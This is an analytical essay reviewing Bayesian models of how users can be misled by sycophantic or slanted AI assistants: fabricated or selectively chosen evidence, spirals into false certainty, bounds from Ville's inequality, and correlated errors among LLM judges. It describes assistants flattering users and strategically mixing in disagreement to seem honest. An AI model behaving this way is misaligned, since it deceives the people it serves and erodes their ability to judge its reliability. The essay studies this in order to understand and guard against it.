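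Of such users who start at 50:50, half receive the same kind of evidence an honest assistant would give if the claim were true, and half receive the kind it would give if the claim were false. Both groups need about 60 answers on average to become 99% sure of their conclusion. The average belief stays at 50% because the two groups balance. A user who starts 90% sure of the claim has a 90% chance of becoming certain that it is true and a 10% chance of becoming certain that it is false. For either starting belief, the outcome does not depend on whether the claim is actually true.

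This balance holds only when the evidence is drawn from the user's own hypothesis. An assistant that always invents support exaggerates the user's view. If she is 70% sure of the claim, she hears support for it 70% of the time instead of 54%, and her expected belief rises to 72.7%. With such an assistant, a user who starts out 69% sure of the claim has a 90% chance of ending up certain of it, compared with 69% in Batista and Griffiths's model. This cruder form of sycophancy therefore leaves her better off if the claim is true and worse off if it is false.

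The balance also requires every answer to be sycophantic. If the assistant follows Batista and Griffiths's rule with probability π and otherwise answers impartially, a fraction 0.4 + 0.2πq of its answers supports the falsehood. The average belief then moves towards the truth for any π below 1, and false certainty is stable only if π is above one half. When π is below one half, the impartial answers are enough to bring every user to the truth eventually.

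## Allowing the user to doubt the assistant

A naive user can't learn that her assistant is biased, because she gives that possibility no probability. An informed user considers several selection rules and learns about the assistant and the world together. She gives a probability to every combination of a hypothesis H and a rule r, and after hearing answer a to her statement u she updates them all:

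$$P(H, r \mid a, u) \propto P(a \mid H, r, u)\,P(H, r).$$

Her belief in the claim is the total probability of the combinations in which it is true. A surprising answer can now change what she believes about the claim, the assistant or both.

### When the answers cannot settle the question

If the informed user's list includes the assistant's real rule, the true hypothesis combined with that rule predicts the answers perfectly. But a false hypothesis combined with some rule on her list may predict them just as well. She can be sure of learning the truth only if no false hypothesis can do this, a condition statisticians call *identification*.

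A fixed slant can leave the user unable to tell whether a claim is true, no matter how many answers they see. In the running example, if the claim is true and the assistant invents evidence for "false" in 30% of its answers, 58% of all answers go against the claim. The share is also 58% if the claim is false and a nearly impartial assistant invents evidence for "true" in 3.3% of its answers, since 0.6 × 0.967 = 0.58.

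Knowing which side the assistant favours helps the user, but does not always reveal whether a claim is true. If any slant must be towards "false", a false claim would produce at least 60% opposing answers, so a share of 58% would show that the claim is true. But a share of 70% would fit both a true claim with a 50% slant and a false claim with a 25% slant.

What does the user believe when the answers fit both? Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the formula. Let x be the long-run share of answers against the claim, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the probability densities that she gave to that share beforehand if the claim is true and if it is false. Her odds on "false" approach

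$$\frac{P(H{=}0)}{P(H{=}1)} \times \frac{f_0(x)}{f_1(x)}.$$

Her initial opinion of the assistant therefore never stops affecting her conclusions. The table compares a naive user with two users who think the assistant is equally likely to slant towards either side. The open-minded user considers every slant rate s from 0 to 1 equally likely. The trusting user expects a slant rate of 10% on average, with density 9(1 − s)⁸. All three users initially give the claim a 50% chance of being true, and it is true.

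| Slant towards "false" | Answers against the claim | Naive user's final belief in "false" | Open-minded user's | Trusting user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 100% | 50% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 100% | 60% | 97% |

The trusting user considers a 30% slant possible, but she thinks a 3.3% slant is so much more likely that she ends up 93% sure of the falsehood. The open-minded user avoids that error, but when the slant is 10% she learns nothing, while the naive user learns the truth.

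Doubt may also take a very long time to have any effect. Suppose a user is 95% sure that the assistant is impartial and otherwise has the open-minded user's beliefs. At a 30% slant, she is 99.6% sure of the falsehood after 1,000 typical answers. The slanted assistant opposes the claim in 58% of its answers, while an impartial one would oppose it in 60% if the claim were false, and it takes thousands of answers to tell these rates apart. Her confidence falls to 75% only after about 8,000 answers, on its way back to 50%.

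Acemoglu and colleagues mainly ask whether two people who see the same evidence will come to agree. In their leading example, each person is almost certain that she knows how often the signals point the right way, but allows a small chance that the signals are worthless. Their frequencies differ slightly. Each expects to see her own frequency and learn the truth. She also expects the other person to find that frequency puzzling, decide that the signals are worthless and return to her original opinion. If their initial beliefs were 1/3 and 2/3, they end up at least about a third apart, however small their doubts about the signals were.

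The paper proves that for every model in which people are certain how to read the evidence, some vanishingly small doubt produces lasting disagreement of this kind, though not every small doubt does. In one family of examples, people still come to agree if the probability of an unexpected frequency falls off quickly with its distance from the expected one, as in a normal distribution, but they go on disagreeing if it falls off slowly, as a power of that distance. Even then, their beliefs can stay very close for a long time before they separate. Two users who read identical answers and have almost identical opinions of the assistant could therefore agree for months and still eventually disagree.

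### The trace that sycophancy leaves

Sycophancy is easier to identify than a fixed slant because the assistant's answers change with what the user says. Suppose the claim is true and the assistant invents support for the user's view half the time. It supports the claim in 80% of its answers when she says "true" and in 30% when she says "false". If the claim were false, the figures would be 70% and 20%. She can infer the sycophancy rate π from the gap between the two shares, and then use their level to infer whether the claim is true. This works for any π below 1.

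She has to state both views to see the gap. If she always says "false", she hears support for the claim 30% of the time, which also fits a false claim and a sycophancy rate of 25%.

An assistant that selects from two true items leaves a smaller trace, but the claim remains identifiable even at π = 1. For any π, the average of the two shares is 60% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false.

An informed user also gives less weight to agreement than to disagreement. Suppose she initially considers all values of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the assistant may invent support. If she says "true" and the assistant agrees, she multiplies her odds on the claim by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, while a naive user would multiply them by 1.5. If the assistant disagrees, she divides her odds by 1.5, because the assistant contradicts her only when it answers impartially.

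Repeated agreement soon stops moving her. If she says "true" n times and the assistant agrees every time, her odds on the claim are

$$1.5 \times \frac{1-0.6^{\,n+1}}{1-0.4^{\,n+1}},$$

which never exceeds 1.5. Her belief in the claim therefore stays below 60%, while twelve such answers would make a naive user 99% sure. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same reaction in a university president who must decide on a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there impress her, and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt what she was told about the journal.

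### How often informed users spiral

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user of this kind, who starts with a uniform belief about π. They built the model in layers, starting with an impartial chatbot and a naive user who believes she is talking to it. The next layer is a sycophantic chatbot that picks whatever would please that naive user. The informed user interprets the answers she receives as coming from the sycophantic chatbot, with an unknown π.

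On average, the simulated users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. When π was low, they became increasingly confident of the truth. When π was high, they discounted what the chatbot told them, and their confidence stayed near 50%.

Far fewer informed users spiralled than naive users, but their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6, where the sycophancy was obvious enough for users to detect quickly. With a chatbot restricted to true items, the rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 and kept rising with π. Informed users were therefore more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented ones, the reverse of the result for naive users.

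Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection among true facts is harder to detect than invention, and a rough calculation supports this. If a user states each view in 50 of the 100 rounds, the gap between the two shares has a standard error of about 10 percentage points from chance. At π = 0.2, invention produces a gap of 20 points, while selection from two true items produces a gap of about 10, which is barely distinguishable from chance. At π = 0.6, the gap is 29 points for selection and 60 for invention, which is then unmistakable.

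Among informed users, a chatbot that invented items at random generally caused fewer spirals than one that invented them sycophantically, except at π of 0.8 and above. An informed user can spot sycophantic inventions because they follow her statements. Random inventions show no such pattern, and at those rates she rarely gets an honest answer to compare them with.

### Whether ideal Bayesians spiral

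Bayes' rule does not make a user immune to manipulation. The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper refers to "ideal Bayesians", a phrase others have repeated, and United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes such a person as someone who "by definition, should be immune to manipulation". But the users who spiral up to half the time are the naive ones, who are certain of something false about the assistant, as is the user in Batista and Griffiths's model.

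For a user whose beliefs about the assistant are correctly specified, there is a strict limit on spirals. Suppose the claim is true and let O be her current odds on the falsehood. Each possible answer a multiplies O by P(a | H=0)/P(a | H=1), where both probabilities are averages over the rules she still thinks possible. If the answers really arrive with the probabilities she expects under H=1, the average of her new odds is

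$$\sum_a P(a\mid H{=}1)\; O\,\frac{P(a\mid H{=}0)}{P(a\mid H{=}1)} \;=\; O\sum_a P(a\mid H{=}0) \;=\; O.$$

So her odds on the falsehood do not grow on average. (*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states the more familiar version, that a Bayesian's expectation of her future belief equals her present belief.) By Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and does not grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. A user who starts at 50:50 has odds of 1, and 99% certainty means odds of 99. Her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is therefore at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long the conversation lasts.

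Even with an assistant that she correctly knows to be impartial, her chance is 1 in 130, which is close to this limit. Her chance is less than 1 in 99 only because her odds jump from 86 to 130, skipping 99.

The same argument rules out lasting false certainty because, as with an impartial assistant, odds that do not grow on average converge to a finite value. The informed users who spiral in the simulations would eventually have recovered.

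The 1/99 is an average over the rules she considers, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. The chance can be higher with some assistants if it is lower with others, as in the simulations, where the rate rises and then falls with π. If she gave weight w to the rule her assistant really follows, her chance of a spiral with that assistant is at most 1/(99w). For w = 10%, this is about 10%. For w = 1%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A user who barely considers the real rule therefore has little more protection than a naive one.

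The limit also depends on how strongly she believes the false claim at the start. If she is already 90% sure of it, her odds start at 9 to 1 and the limit rises to 9/99, or 1 in 11.

The claim about ideal Bayesians reduces to a small increase over the impartial baseline, but that increase can still matter. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Some of them might act on a false belief before they recover from it.

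### What an assistant can do to a user who knows its rule

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to *Bayesian persuasion*, an idea from economics. For example, a prosecutor can choose how to investigate a defendant but must report what he finds. He can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how he chose the investigation.

For example, suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor designs a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged, who make up 60% of defendants.

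As the analogy shows, knowing a source's strategy does not make a person immune to it. But the prosecutor's success depends on the judge's low standard of proof. If the judge required 99% certainty, the test could flag at most 0.43% of innocent defendants, and the conviction rate would rise only from 30% to 30.3%. Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a spiral is also 99%. A persuader who wanted a user at 50:50 to believe the falsehood could reach the limit set by Ville's inequality, bringing her to that threshold in 1 out of 99 cases in which the claim is true. Persuasion theory therefore explains both why the excess need not be zero and why it must be small.

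The two situations differ in other ways. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, but the sycophantic chatbot supports whichever view the user has just stated. The judge knows the investigation's design, while the informed user has to estimate π. The prosecutor designs his test for a judge who understands it; the simulated chatbot chooses its answers to please a naive user.

That last difference matters if developers train assistants on the approval of people who have learned to expect flattery. An assistant might then mix in some disagreement, which an informed user takes as a sign of honesty. The limit would still hold if she gave this strategy a reasonable weight, but it would no longer apply if she expected only cruder sycophancy, because her model would be misspecified again.

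A user can also know about one kind of bias and be misled by another. Suppose she has heard about sycophancy but not about fixed slants, and her assistant invents evidence for "false" in 30% of its answers. She notices that the answers do not depend on what she says, concludes that the assistant is honest, and becomes nearly certain of the falsehood. She then almost stops saying "true", which makes it harder to rule out that the assistant is just agreeing with her. This lowers her confidence in the falsehood slightly, and in the long run it averages about 99.6%.

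### Using one's own judgement as a yardstick

Outside these models, people often judge a source by comparing it with what they already think, rather than starting with a list of selection rules and a probability for each. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) studies a person who follows the news on a series of issues and never learns the truth about any of them. For each issue, she has a report from a source and her own rough judgement, based on experience or reasoning. She knows that her judgement is noisy but is certain that it has no political bias.

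Let a be the correlation of her judgement with the truth and b its correlation with a political position. Let α and β be the same two correlations for the source. If political positions are unrelated to the truth, she observes a correlation of aα + bβ between her judgement and the source's reports. Because she believes that b is zero, she divides by a to estimate the source's accuracy:

$$\text{trust} = \alpha + \frac{b}{a}\,\beta.$$

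When her own judgement is poor, a is small, and even a slight bias has a large effect. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.18, she gives an unbiased source with accuracy 0.9 a trust of 0.9. She gives a source with accuracy 0.6 and a bias of 0.4 in her direction a trust of 0.96, so she prefers the biased source. If the same bias goes the other way, her trust is only 0.24. Someone who knows little about climate science, for instance, would expect even a perfect source to match her own views only weakly, so a slightly better match looks to her like strong evidence of quality.

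In this way, two people with small opposite biases can come to trust opposite sources and disagree about almost everything. Reading a variety of sources may not help, because each person judges them all with the same biased judgement. People may also become overconfident. If a source agrees with them more than should be possible given how accurate they think they are, they can explain it only by deciding that their own judgement is better than they thought.

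Gentzkow and colleagues assume that sources do not respond to the person's own judgement. A sycophantic assistant does, which makes her judgement an even less reliable test of its accuracy. With a = 0.2, a perfectly accurate and independent source would have a correlation of 0.2 with her views. An assistant with no information about the truth could gain her complete trust by echoing her views just enough to reach the same correlation.

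Giving up the starting point she trusts would not solve the user's problem. The paper shows that without one, a person could never rule out that a source is perfectly accurate, worthless, or the exact opposite of the truth. This is the identification problem again, and even an imperfect independent check can help with it.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows how much a rough check can achieve when a person compares two chatbots. One knows the answer, a number between −1 and 1, and the other knows nothing. Each is rewarded only for being chosen. The person's own estimate is off by no more than a known amount, so she can reject any answer too far from it. In the equilibrium best for her, the informed chatbot tells the truth, and the ignorant one gives each answer as often as a truthful one would.

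If her estimate is always within 0.25 of the truth, the ignorant chatbot's answer passes this check about 23% of the time. When it does, she has an even chance of picking the right one, so she chooses correctly about 89% of the time overall. People who know more are more likely to learn the exact answer, so the same pair of chatbots can widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed users. When some answers are more likely than others from the start, the ignorant chatbot may avoid extreme answers and give ones she already finds plausible.

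Watching what other people conclude is a weaker check. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang, 2026) considers people who each receive a private signal and see the decisions of everyone before them. Nobody knows whether the signals are informative or pure noise. An observer who saw the signals would eventually find out, but one who sees only the decisions may not. If noise rarely produces extreme signals, people soon copy one another, and their consensus looks the same as one based on real information. If noise often produces extreme signals, people keep breaking with the consensus, which reveals that the signals are uninformative. A user who is reassured that many others reached the same conclusion with the same assistant may therefore be relying on a consensus based on noise.

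### Mistakes in combining trust and belief

The 1/99 limit holds only if the user learns about the claim and the assistant in a single step. *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, by Hsiaw and Cheng, argues that people often take two steps. They first use an expert's statements to judge his credibility, then use that credibility and the same statements to decide what is true. The paper calls this *pre-screening*.

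Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and consults a source that is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right 50% of the time). The source says the claim is false. A Bayesian lowers her belief in the claim to 63%. A pre-screener first lowers her estimate of the chance that the source is good from 50% to 34%, because it contradicted her. She then uses this lower estimate to weigh the statement, and her belief in the claim falls only to 70%. If the source had said the claim was true, the Bayesian would have risen to 90% and the pre-screener to 92%.

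The Bayesian's expected belief before she hears the source is 80%, as it must be, while the pre-screener's is 83%. The pre-screener's beliefs tend to move further in the direction she already leans, so Ville's inequality does not protect her, even if she has considered every possible kind of source. An earlier version of Hsiaw and Cheng's paper emphasises that first impressions of credibility cause long-lasting disagreement and that too little trust is hard to undo. With a sycophantic assistant, the first impression is likely to be favourable.

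Other apparent errors may be reasonable responses to doubt. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a person who has been told how a source produces its signals but does not fully believe it. She gives the official description σ a weight τ and an alternative description ρ the remaining weight, and then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture

$$\tau\,\sigma(a\mid H) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(a\mid H).$$

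Noor and Yang prove that this is the only way to update that keeps all but one of the properties of Bayesian updating in their setting. The exception is the property that only the *ratio* of an answer's probabilities under the different hypotheses matters, however rare the answer is. Someone who doubts the source should care about rarity. In their example, a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, and the request is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam.

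Suppose that, according to the official description, an answer is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The user gives this description a weight of 0.9 and gives the rest to the possibility that the source is unreliable and would give this answer 1% of the time in either case. If the official probabilities of the answer are 30% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, she multiplies her odds by 2.98, almost the full 3. If they are 0.3% and 0.1%, she multiplies her odds by only 1.95. Noor and Yang show that this kind of doubt can also produce a form of confirmation bias. They cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the description they were given.

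Whether incomplete trust helps a user of a slanted assistant depends on how she thinks the assistant behaves when it isn't impartial. The assistant discussed earlier invents evidence for "false" in 30% of its answers. Suppose she gives the impartial description a weight of 0.7. If she thinks the other answers are coin flips, she expects 43% of answers to go against a true claim and 57% to go against a false one. When the claim is true, 58% of answers actually go against it, so she still comes to believe it is false, though more slowly than with full trust. If she thinks the other answers always go against the claim, she expects 58% against a true claim and 72% against a false one, so she learns the truth.

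## Ranking the wrong assumptions by the harm they do

The size of a mistake is a poor guide to the harm it does. A user who gives every answer more than three times its proper weight can still learn the truth, while one who is slightly wrong about what an assistant leaves out may keep making errors indefinitely. We should instead rank mistakes by how they affect the drift of the user's belief. A mistake is most dangerous if it gives the drift the wrong sign. It is also dangerous if the user keeps counting answers that no longer bring new evidence. If the drift keeps its sign and new evidence keeps coming, the mistake changes only how fast she learns. This can still do harm, because a user who becomes 99% sure too early may act on a false belief before later answers correct it.

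### Overrating the evidence

Suppose the claim is true and the assistant is impartial, but the user thinks that each item of evidence points the right way 80% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. A supporting answer adds ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.386, to her log odds instead of 0.405, and an opposing answer subtracts the same amount. Since 60% of the answers support the claim, her log odds still rise on average, by 0.277 per answer instead of 0.081. She will learn the truth, and sooner than a user with the right model.

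However, she becomes 99% sure once one side has 4 more answers than the other, so a short run of bad luck can mislead her. The chance that opposing answers are ever n ahead is (2/3)ⁿ.

| Accuracy she assumes (really 60%) | Lead needed for 99% certainty | Average number of answers to reach 99% on the truth | Chance of ever being 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23 | 115 | 0.009% |
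| 60% | 12 | 60 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 6 | 30 | 9% |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 90% | 3 | 15 | 30% |
| 99% | 1 | 5 | 67% |

A user who assumes 80% and keeps asking recovers quickly from false certainty, needing about 20 more answers on average to return to even odds. But if she stops as soon as she is 99% sure of either side, she is wrong 16.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a user with the right model.

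If the assistant is slanted, neither overrating nor discounting all its answers equally changes the slant rate above which the user drifts toward the falsehood instead of the truth. Above that rate, overrating them only makes her reach the falsehood faster.

This depends on her overrating both sides equally. Suppose she correctly expects 40% of answers to support a false claim, but expects 80% to support a true one. Each supporting answer then doubles her odds, while each opposing answer divides them by three. With an impartial assistant and a true claim, her drift is

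$$0.6\ln 2-0.4\ln 3\approx-0.024,$$

so she becomes certain that the claim is false. She expects so much support for a true claim that the real 60% disappoints her. The reversal happens whenever she expects a true claim to get more than about 78% support.

### Counting one fact many times

If a user treats twelve answers that all rest on one fact as twelve separate facts, she becomes 99% sure of whatever that fact supports, but she will be wrong 40% of the time. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied it in laboratory experiments.

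The harm done by mistaking repetition for new evidence depends on whether new facts keep arriving. If the assistant states each fact three times and then moves on to a new one, the user gives each fact three times its proper weight. She becomes 99% sure once one side leads by 4 facts. Her chance of being temporarily certain of the wrong side is therefore 20%, the same as for a user who assumes 80% accuracy, and she still learns the truth eventually. But if the facts run out and the assistant keeps rephrasing the old ones, she becomes certain of whichever side has more of them. If the assistant is impartial, that is the wrong side 40% of the time with one fact, 32% with 5, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101.

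Repetition can do great harm even when new facts arrive, if people learn from one another. Eyster and Rabin's *Rational and Naive Herding* studies people who act in turn, each thinking that every earlier action reflects only that person's private information. Suppose each person finds one item of evidence and hears how confident everyone before her is. The third person adds the first two people's log odds to her own evidence, but the second person's log odds already include the first person's item, so the third counts it twice. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times.

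In this calculation, the first item always counts as much as all the later ones combined. There is a 40% chance that it is misleading, and if it is, the group eventually becomes certain of the falsehood, however much accurate evidence later people find. Eyster and Rabin point out that fully rational people, by contrast, are right 99% of the time when they are 99% confident. An AI user may run into the same problem as the group when her assistant summarises web pages that have copied from one another.

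Overcorrecting for repetition also does harm. Huang reports that Bohren (2016) studied people who misjudge the correlation between other people's actions. Bohren found that those who greatly overestimate how much of what they see is new can get stuck in a false belief, while those who overestimate the repetition by enough never settle on a belief.

### Asking several assistants

A user who doubts one assistant can ask another, but the second opinion adds little if both make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a standard benchmark, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent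 judges is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Consulting more models with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

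Suppose a user asks two assistants a yes-or-no question. Each is right 92% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so both are right 88.8% of the time and both are wrong 4.8% of the time. If they agree, she should be 94.9% sure of their answer, only about 3 percentage points more than if she had asked one assistant. If she wrongly thinks their errors are independent, she will be 99.2% sure.

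The same pattern appeared in tests on other tasks. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors overlapped so much that their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

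Better models don't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for who made them. When models graded other models, they overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A user who asks a second assistant to check the first may likewise have a wrong answer confirmed because both assistants make the same mistake.

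Taking a vote may even be worse than asking one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user cannot tell which model is right without other evidence. The models' confidence may not help her either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared, although that comparison rests on only a handful of questions.

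Mixing strong and weak models is not an obvious remedy. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07, but the open models made more errors. A majority vote of six leading and five open models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three.

All these tests used questions with an agreed answer and compared only the models' conclusions. A user who reads the models' reasons might notice that they rely on the same source. These tests' method can't measure the overlap on contested questions, because there is no agreed answer for counting errors.

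### Misjudging the data behind a prediction

A single answer can correct some of a user's false beliefs and create others. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a clinician who must choose between a dose of 10 and a dose of 20. Software trained on 1,000 past patients predicts how long a patient will survive but ignores the dose. The researchers made the clinician's beliefs wrong one at a time and compared her decisions with and without the prediction.

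The software's prediction corrected the doctor when she was wrong about how well the treatment works, and her patients did better. But if she was wrong about the doses that past patients had received, the prediction could distort a correct belief about the treatment, and some of her patients did worse than they would have without the software.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. For a patient of weight 80, survival in months is 4 plus the dose times the benefit per unit. Past patients of that weight received an average dose of 12, and each unit added one month, so the software predicts 16 months. A clinician who knows that the average dose was 12 can calculate a benefit of (16 − 4)/12 = 1 month per unit, whatever she believed before. If she is wrongly sure that it was 26, she calculates a benefit of (16 − 4)/26, or 0.46 months per unit. She gives the higher dose only if she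 expects the extra 10 units to add more than 5 months. She now expects 4.6, so she chooses the lower dose, and the patient lives 10 months less. Without the software, she would have kept her correct estimate and given the higher dose.

In the simulations, the clinician was not completely sure about past doses, so she revised both beliefs and the distortion was smaller. Being wrong about other influences on survival also distorted her estimate, but it affected her decisions only when the error was extreme. Being wrong about past patients' weights led to harmful decisions only when the software used the wrong kind of formula.

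Nyberg and colleagues point out that making the clinician more rational would not help. Their simulations cover only a single prediction and simple linear relationships, so they do not show whether a series of predictions would eventually reveal her mistake. They suggest asking real users about these beliefs before introducing such software, simulating each user's decisions, and identifying which belief causes the harm.

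### Whether small mistakes stay small

No user's model of her assistant is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model can have disastrous results. Economists have proved theorems on both sides, mostly about people who learn from one another's decisions. In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) prove that if people would learn the truth with correct models, they will also learn it with models that are close enough to correct, even if those models are wrong in different ways. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick and colleagues (2020) prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about other people's preferences can lead everyone to the same belief, whatever the truth. This theorem and Zhao's 2026 result about slightly wrong display probabilities are compatible with Bohren and Hauser's theorem, though they seem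 to contradict it, because the theorems rest on different assumptions about the evidence.

**Whether evidence keeps its strength.** Bohren and Hauser assume that new evidence stays informative however confident people become. They ensure this by including a few people who ignore everyone else and act on their own information. The running example with an impartial assistant also meets this condition, because each answer favours the truth by 0.081 on average at every level of belief. With a small slant, the answers still favour the truth on average.

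The margin can disappear if people seek weaker evidence as they become surer. In the earlier example from the 2021 paper by Frick and colleagues, a person seeking feedback on her ability gets good news with probability γω + β, where ω is her ability, γ is the effort she puts into getting feedback, and β is the rate of good news everyone gets. Suppose her ability is 0.2 but she thinks it might be 0.4, and β is 0.30 but she thinks it is 0.29. The table shows how often she gets good news.

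| Effort | Actual rate of good news | Rate she expects if her ability is 0.2 | Rate she expects if her ability is 0.4 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 39% | 49% | 0.2 (true) |
| 0.05 | 31% | 30% | 31% | 0.4 (false) |

Her effort falls towards zero as she becomes certain of either ability, so the false hypothesis eventually fits better and she comes to believe it. A smaller mistake about β would have the same effect, but only once her effort had fallen further. In this example, she would learn the truth if her effort never fell below about 0.1. More generally, Frick and colleagues show that a steady supply of evidence that she gets without effort protects her against small mistakes, but weaker evidence protects her only against smaller mistakes.

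A rational AI user may also reduce her checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Very small differences in ability can determine whether a worker does the task herself, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. In a calculation using the paper's example payoffs, a worker of middling efficiency checks with an effort of 0.68 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if the AI is right 65% of the time, and 0.39 if it is right 80% of the time. She stops checking once it is right about 94% of the time. A worker who wrongly believed the AI was that accurate would also stop, and would lose the evidence that could have corrected her belief.

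**Small mistakes do less harm when the hypotheses are far apart.** In the 2020 paper by Frick and colleagues, people estimate a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a product's quality. Each person repeatedly sees what a random other person has chosen. Suppose people are slightly more willing to buy than others think. Whatever quality they all believe in, purchases are then slightly higher than they expect, so they raise their estimates. This increases purchases, and the cycle repeats. If quality can take only a few separate values, a slight surprise is not enough to make the next value fit better. Frick and colleagues show that people in this setting still learn the true quality despite small mistakes about each other.

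Something similar can happen to a single user who asks for a number. Suppose a treatment really adds 10 months of life. With probability π, the assistant repeats the user's current estimate plus one month, and otherwise it gives an honest figure. If she averages all its answers, her estimate settles at

$$10+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Her estimate settles at 11 months if half the answers are echoes, 19 if 90% are, and 109 if 99% are. If all of them are, it rises without limit. A flattering error of one month therefore does almost no harm when honest answers are common, but enormous harm when they are rare.

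A wrong assumption does more harm if it makes a user treat some evidence as conclusive. In Zhao's proof, learning fails because people treat gaps in the record as conclusive, even though there are only two hypotheses and people keep receiving new private evidence. A user might be sure that her assistant always warns of a dangerous drug interaction, when it fails to do so 1% of the time. If she starts at even odds, its silence should make her 99% sure that the drugs are safe together. Instead she becomes completely sure, and no later evidence can change her mind.

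Zhao's result is less drastic than universal false certainty. It shows only that the chance of a wrong decision never falls below the chance of a missing item times the chance that a person's own evidence points the wrong way. If these are 1% and 40%, at least 0.4% of decisions will be wrong. Zhao also uses a different true display rule for each size of mistake, so for any one rule, a small enough mistake might still be harmless.

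A user who asks one assistant a yes-or-no question is closest to Bohren and Hauser's case, because she considers two separate hypotheses and keeps a single growing record of answers. In Zhao's paper and the 2020 paper by Frick and colleagues, each person instead sees a different sample of other people's decisions. If the assistant always has new evidence, a slightly wrong model will do her no lasting harm. She loses this protection if her questions become less probing as she grows more certain, if she asks for a number from an assistant that mostly echoes her, or if she treats silence as proof.

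### A mistake that helps

Underrating other people's information can help a group. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies people who decide one after another, each seeing some private evidence and all earlier decisions. People with correct models tend to copy their predecessors, so a wrong consensus can last a long time. Those who slightly underrate their predecessors' evidence rely more on their own. Each makes a worse decision than she would with a correct model, but later people can learn more about her evidence from it.

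Underestimating how often people get very strong evidence helps only up to a point. Suppose the chance of private evidence strong enough to push someone's belief in one side below q is roughly proportional to q^α when q is small, so a higher α means very strong evidence is rarer. If the true α is 2, people with correct models all eventually decide correctly, but the expected number who decide wrongly before then is infinite. If people think α is 2.5, that number is finite. If they think it is 3 or more, they trust one another too little to ever reach a lasting consensus. If they think it is below 2, they trust one another too much and may settle permanently on the wrong decision.

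An isolated user gets no such benefit, because nobody learns from her decisions.

### The ranking

The table ranks the mistakes by how lasting and widespread their worst effects are. The figures come from the examples above and the running example. The order of the middle entries is partly a matter of judgement, because those mistakes arise in different situations.

| Mistake | Effect on learning | Worst result |
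|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a slant towards a fixed conclusion | Reverses the drift if the slant rate is above 1/6 (invented evidence) or 5/12 (a choice of two true items) | Every user becomes certain of the falsehood |
| Expects far too much support for true claims | Reverses the drift if she expects more than about 78% | Every user becomes certain that a true claim is false |
| Slightly misjudges the background rate of good news while seeking ever weaker evidence | Weakens the evidence until the drift reverses | Certainty in the same conclusion, whatever the truth |
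| Overlooks that the assistant agrees with her | Reverses the drift for users beyond the tipping belief | Up to half of users become certain of the falsehood |
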